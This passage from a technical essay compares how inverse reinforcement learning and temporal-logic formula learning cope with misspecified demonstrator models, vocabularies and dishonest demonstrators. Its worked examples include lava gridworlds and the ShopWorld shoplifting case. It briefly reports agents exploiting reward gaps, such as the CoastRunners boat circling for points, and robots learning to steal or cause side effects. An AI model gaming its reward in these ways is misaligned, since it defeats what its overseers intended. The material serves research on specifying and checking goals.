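Real learners assume that people are roughly rational, so in practice it matters how much harm a small error in that assumption does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a demonstrator may differ from each standard model before the learner draws a wrong conclusion about the reward. They treated two rewards as either equivalent or not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measured the size of the error on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies the same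 way and 1 is the greatest possible distance.

Their results for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are mostly bleak:

- If the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, no guarantee can keep the error below 0.5, a distance that Skalse and Abate call very large.
- A slightly wrong transition function has the same effect.
- If the observed action probabilities are slightly off, as they always are with a finite number of demonstrations, no guarantee can keep the error below any level short of 1.
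- A wrong assumption about how noisy the demonstrator is does no harm in the two standard models that include noise.

Reward shaping explains the result about discounting. Suppose the demonstrator discounts by 0.90 per step and the learner assumes 0.91. The learner can add k(0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) to any reward that fits the demonstrations without changing the fit, because these terms cancel for a planner that discounts by 0.91. They don't fully cancel at the demonstrator's discount factor, which leaves 0.01kΦ(s′) at each step. If Φ is 1 on lava and 0 elsewhere, and k is 1,000, the learned reward includes an extra 10 for each step that ends on lava when evaluated at the demonstrator's discount factor.

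An error about the wind has a similar effect. Suppose the learner believes that the robot slips 1/32 of the time. For moves from tiles beside the lava, the learner can add 31 to the reward when the robot slips and subtract 1 when the robot doesn't, and expect an average change of zero. If the true chance of slipping is 1/16, the same change adds an average of 1 per move, which gives the robot a reason to stay beside the lava.

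These theorems concern what a learner can guarantee, and a particular program may still find a good reward. For example, a penalty on large weights would discourage a k of 1,000. But the result about small errors in the observed behaviour holds even if every candidate reward has the same overall size. Two rewards can consist almost entirely of the same shaping, which does not affect behaviour, and differ only in whether they add a small bonus or a small penalty for lava. They produce nearly the same actions but rank policies in opposite ways. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a learner with the wrong discount factor or dynamics is not guaranteed to find a reward that has even the right optimal policies.

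Skalse and Abate point out that a smaller set of candidate rewards might avoid some of these results. For instance, a reward that depends only on the colour of the current tile cannot contain the shaping term in the lava example. They add that the true reward must then be in the smaller set, which is the same condition formula learners face.

No comparable theorem appears to exist for formulas. The closest work is by Chou and colleagues, who study what a learner can infer under different assumptions about the demonstrator. The weakest assumption is that the demonstrator satisfies the formula but may not choose an efficient overall plan. Any formula that is true of the demonstrations then fits, including one that is true of every possible trace. A stronger assumption is that the demonstrator takes a less efficient path to enter or avoid a region only if the formula requires it. The strongest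 is that the demonstrator follows the best possible plan. Chou and colleagues prove that stronger assumptions leave fewer candidate formulas, but they do not study what happens when an assumption is false.

Their program assumes that a demonstration has a cost at most 1 + δ times that of the best plan, so any trajectory with a cost lower than the demonstration's divided by 1 + δ must break the rule. In a made-up example, the true rule is to avoid lava, the shortest safe route takes 10 steps and a route through lava takes 8. The demonstrator takes 13, so the correct δ is 0.3.

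| Assumed δ | Routes that must break the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Shorter than 10.8 steps | Rejects the true rule, because the 10-step route obeys it |
| 0.3 | Shorter than 10 steps | Accepts the true rule and excludes the lava route |
| 0.5 | Shorter than 8.7 steps | Accepts the true rule and excludes the lava route |
| 0.7 | Shorter than 7.6 steps | Finds no evidence against crossing lava |

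Unlike a reward learner with unrestricted rewards, this learner can be somewhat wrong about the demonstrator and still get exactly the right answer. If the error grows past a certain point, the answer changes abruptly.

The KL score behaves in the same way. In the earlier example with ten demonstrations, a strict rule with a chance rate of 0.05 beat an easy rule even though the demonstrator had broken the strict rule once. The easy rule would win only if the program overestimated that chance rate nearly sevenfold, at about 0.34. When two candidates have similar scores, a small error can change the result. In the recharge example without "brown", the learner returned the wrong rule when it held in four of five demonstrations, but raising that rule's chance rate from 0.01 to 0.013 makes the learner return no extra rule.

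This tolerance is some evidence that logical structure reduces misspecification, but it comes from choosing among a short list of distinct candidates, and a reward learner that did the same would have it too.

### What a learner infers from shoplifters

No notation can correct for demonstrators who deliberately do the wrong thing. In ShopWorld, an example from Arnold and colleagues, an agent with $50 enters a shop that sells a trinket for $30. The trinket is worth 60 to the agent. If it leaves without paying, it has a small chance of being caught. The penalty for being caught is 100, and the penalty for each step in the shop is 0.1.

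Ignoring the small time penalty, buying the trinket is worth 60 − 30 = 30 and stealing it is worth 60 − 100c, where c is the chance of being caught, so stealing is better when c is below about 30%. Arnold and colleagues grant that any system that learns morality by observation could learn to shoplift from such agents, but they argue that the opacity of IRL makes the learner hard to retrain by other means, such as talking to it.

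They don't say what a formula learner would infer, but the KL score gives an idea. Suppose a shopper acting at random leaves with a trinket they have paid for 20% of the time, leaves with an unpaid one 20% of the time, and otherwise leaves with nothing. Ten demonstrators all leave with a trinket, and the program compares three formulas:

- F(outside ∧ holding ∧ paid)
- F(outside ∧ holding)
- F(outside ∧ holding ∧ ¬paid)

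The table gives the score per demonstration.

| Shoplifters among the ten | Leave with it, paid | Leave with it | Leave with it, unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.92 | Excluded (below chance) |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 10 | Excluded (below chance) | 0.92 | 1.61 |

With one thief, the learner treats the theft as a failed attempt to shop honestly and returns the right rule. With ten, it returns a formula that requires theft. A manager will see the error at once if they read the formula, "leave with the trinket, unpaid." A program could also find it if someone supplies the shop's own rule, G ¬(outside ∧ holding ∧ ¬paid), which the formula contradicts.

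With two to eight thieves among the demonstrators, the learner returns "leave with the trinket". A robot that follows this formula has no reason to pay, and can save a step by walking out. Most readers would take paying for granted, so the bad data stays hidden unless someone thinks to ask whether the formula allows theft. If the vocabulary lacked "paid", the learner would return the same formula even if every demonstrator were a thief.

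*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* allows for mistakes in the recorded values, but its method would not solve this problem because the recordings of the thieves are accurate.

Theft can be even harder to spot in a reward function. Suppose an IRL learner recovers the thieves' reward exactly. That reward is positive for trinkets and negative for spending money and getting caught. An honest shopper has the same three preferences plus a reluctance to steal, so a reviewer would have to notice that this reluctance is missing.

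The formula that requires theft is worse than the thieves' reward in one respect. If the shop installs cameras and the chance of being caught rises to 50%, an agent with the thieves' reward will buy the trinket. An agent whose goal is to leave without paying will keep stealing, because its formula does not include a term for being caught.

As with the lava rule, the formula is easier to correct than the reward function. Once the manager adds the shop's rule to "leave with the trinket", a robot that obeys both has to pay. A reward function instead needs a penalty large enough to make stealing worth less than buying. If the chance of being caught is 5%, stealing is worth 55 and buying 30, so the penalty must exceed 25. If the price rises to $50, buying is worth only 10 and the penalty must exceed 45.

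### The letter and the spirit of a rule

A learner can also infer exactly the rule that people state and still miss what they want. Arnold and Scheutz call what it misses the spirit of a norm. If a sign on a plate of cookies reads "Take One", a guest could obey it by letting each colleague take a cookie and then taking the plate itself, with all the remaining cookies on it. A shopper in the lane for 12 items or fewer could buy 12 giant cases of bottles. Both would annoy the people nearby without breaking the rule as written.

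They also describe a real case from Pittsburgh, where a delivery robot stopped in a curb cut, the ramp between pavement and road, and kept a person in a wheelchair from getting off the crosswalk. Waiting at the kerb for a signal is normally correct, but such rules exist partly to let people cross safely.

The rule for traffic lights can be written as G(redLight → stopped). A car satisfies this formula even if it waits forever at a broken light, or stays put when a police officer waves it on or when a vehicle is about to hit it from behind and the junction is clear. An engineer could add an exception for each case, with a new proposition such as "the light is broken". Arnold and Scheutz doubt that adding exceptions will ever capture the spirit of the rule, because people recognise exceptions that nobody has listed.

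In such cases a clear formula can hide the problem. A model checker will confirm that the waiting car obeys the rule on every possible run, and the engineer may take this as evidence that the car behaves well.

Arnold and Scheutz direct most of their criticism at IRL. An observer cannot tell whether an action was obligatory or just the best option available. If people never do something, it may be forbidden or pointless. The difference matters because passing up the best option loses some reward, while ignoring an obligation may break the law.

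Formula learners face the same ambiguity but tend to turn preferences into obligations, as when the table-setting program required the fork before the spoon. Reward learners may instead treat an obligation as a preference that a large enough benefit can outweigh. In one of Arnold and Scheutz's examples, a robot has never seen anyone push another person in traffic, and a pedestrian is about to step in front of a truck. They argue that an IRL agent would have no incentive to push the pedestrian to safety. A robot that had inferred "never push anyone" would have a reason not to push the pedestrian.

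One proposal is to combine common-sense reasoning with learning from data, so that a robot can explain how it interprets a norm and accept correction. The proposal does not include a working system.

### Exploiting a formula and exploiting a reward

A wrong goal becomes more dangerous when a capable planner pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It learned to score highly by going round in circles and crashing instead of finishing the course.

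A small error in a learned reward can have a similar effect. Suppose recharging is worth 10 and ends the episode, but the learner has mistakenly assigned a reward of 1 to each step on a blue tile. The robot can collect that reward repeatedly, so with γ = 0.95, staying in the water forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, and the robot never recharges.

An agent can't gain by exploiting a gap in a formula repeatedly, because satisfying the formula a thousand times counts no more than satisfying it once. The recharge formula requires the robot to reach a yellow tile but sets no condition on the battery. A planner could therefore have the robot touch the charger for one step and leave with an empty battery. The robot would fail to recharge, but it would gain nothing by touching chargers again. Logical structure thus limits the harm from errors that an agent can repeat.

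Logical structure does not limit side effects. Suppose a robot succeeds with probability 98.0% if it goes through a corridor and 98.1% if it goes through a room where it will break a vase. If the formula doesn't mention vases, a planner that maximises the chance of success will choose the room for the extra 0.1 percentage points. A reward that omits vases can lead to the same choice. Maximising the chance of success also favours exploiting any gap that makes the formula easier to satisfy. For example, a robot that started in red could satisfy the misread navigation formula by doing nothing.

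### Evidence that would separate the two theses

The case that logical structure reduces misspecification is strongest when the task consists of orderings and prohibitions, the vocabulary is adequate, and the demonstrators are mostly competent and well-meaning. The true rule is then short, has no weights to get wrong, and can still be inferred despite an occasional violation or a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator. But someone has to know beforehand that the task is of this kind, and most experiments that favour formulas give that knowledge only to the method that learns formulas.

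A bad vocabulary, a wrong model of the demonstrator or dishonest demonstrations can mislead a formula learner just as they can a reward learner. This supports the view that logical structure only exposes misspecification, so its benefit must come from what people can do with the learned formula. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* argues that agents with explicit norms can point to them when justifying an action, even when two norms conflict. An agent that has only learned which actions to choose cannot represent the conflict. The manager in ShopWorld gets this benefit when a program reports that the learned goal contradicts the shop's rule.

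Exposing a wrong goal helps only if the reviewer notices it. In the capture-the-flag study by Siu and colleagues, people shown a formula that allowed the robot to lose misjudged it more often than not. If reviewers of inferred formulas do no better, d is below one half and they miss most wrong goals.

An experiment to separate the theses would have to measure e and d directly. Researchers could start from the fairer comparison described earlier and give both learners the same number of candidate goals. They would then introduce known faults one at a time, by removing a proposition, giving the learners the wrong wind, mixing in dishonest demonstrations or choosing a true goal that neither learner can express. Reviewers who did not know about the faults would examine half of the results, and robots would act on the other half without review.

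If logical structure reduces misspecification, the formula learner's robots will misbehave less often than the reward learner's, even when nobody reviews the learned goals. If it only exposes misspecification, the two groups will do equally badly without review, and the formula learner's robots will do better only after reviewers correct their goals. The researchers would also have to count how often reviewers change a goal that was already right, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. No published study appears to have measured all of this.

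A learner can also do part of the review itself, by asking the demonstrator about traces that its best candidates classify differently. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* studies this kind of question. In the shop with two thieves, the two best formulas are "leave with the trinket" and "leave with the trinket, having paid", which differ on whether shoplifting is allowed. If the program asks the manager whether a shopper may leave without paying, the answer decides between them before the robot acts. Here the readable difference between the formulas lowers e itself, provided the right formula is among the candidates and the program asks the manager rather than the thieves.
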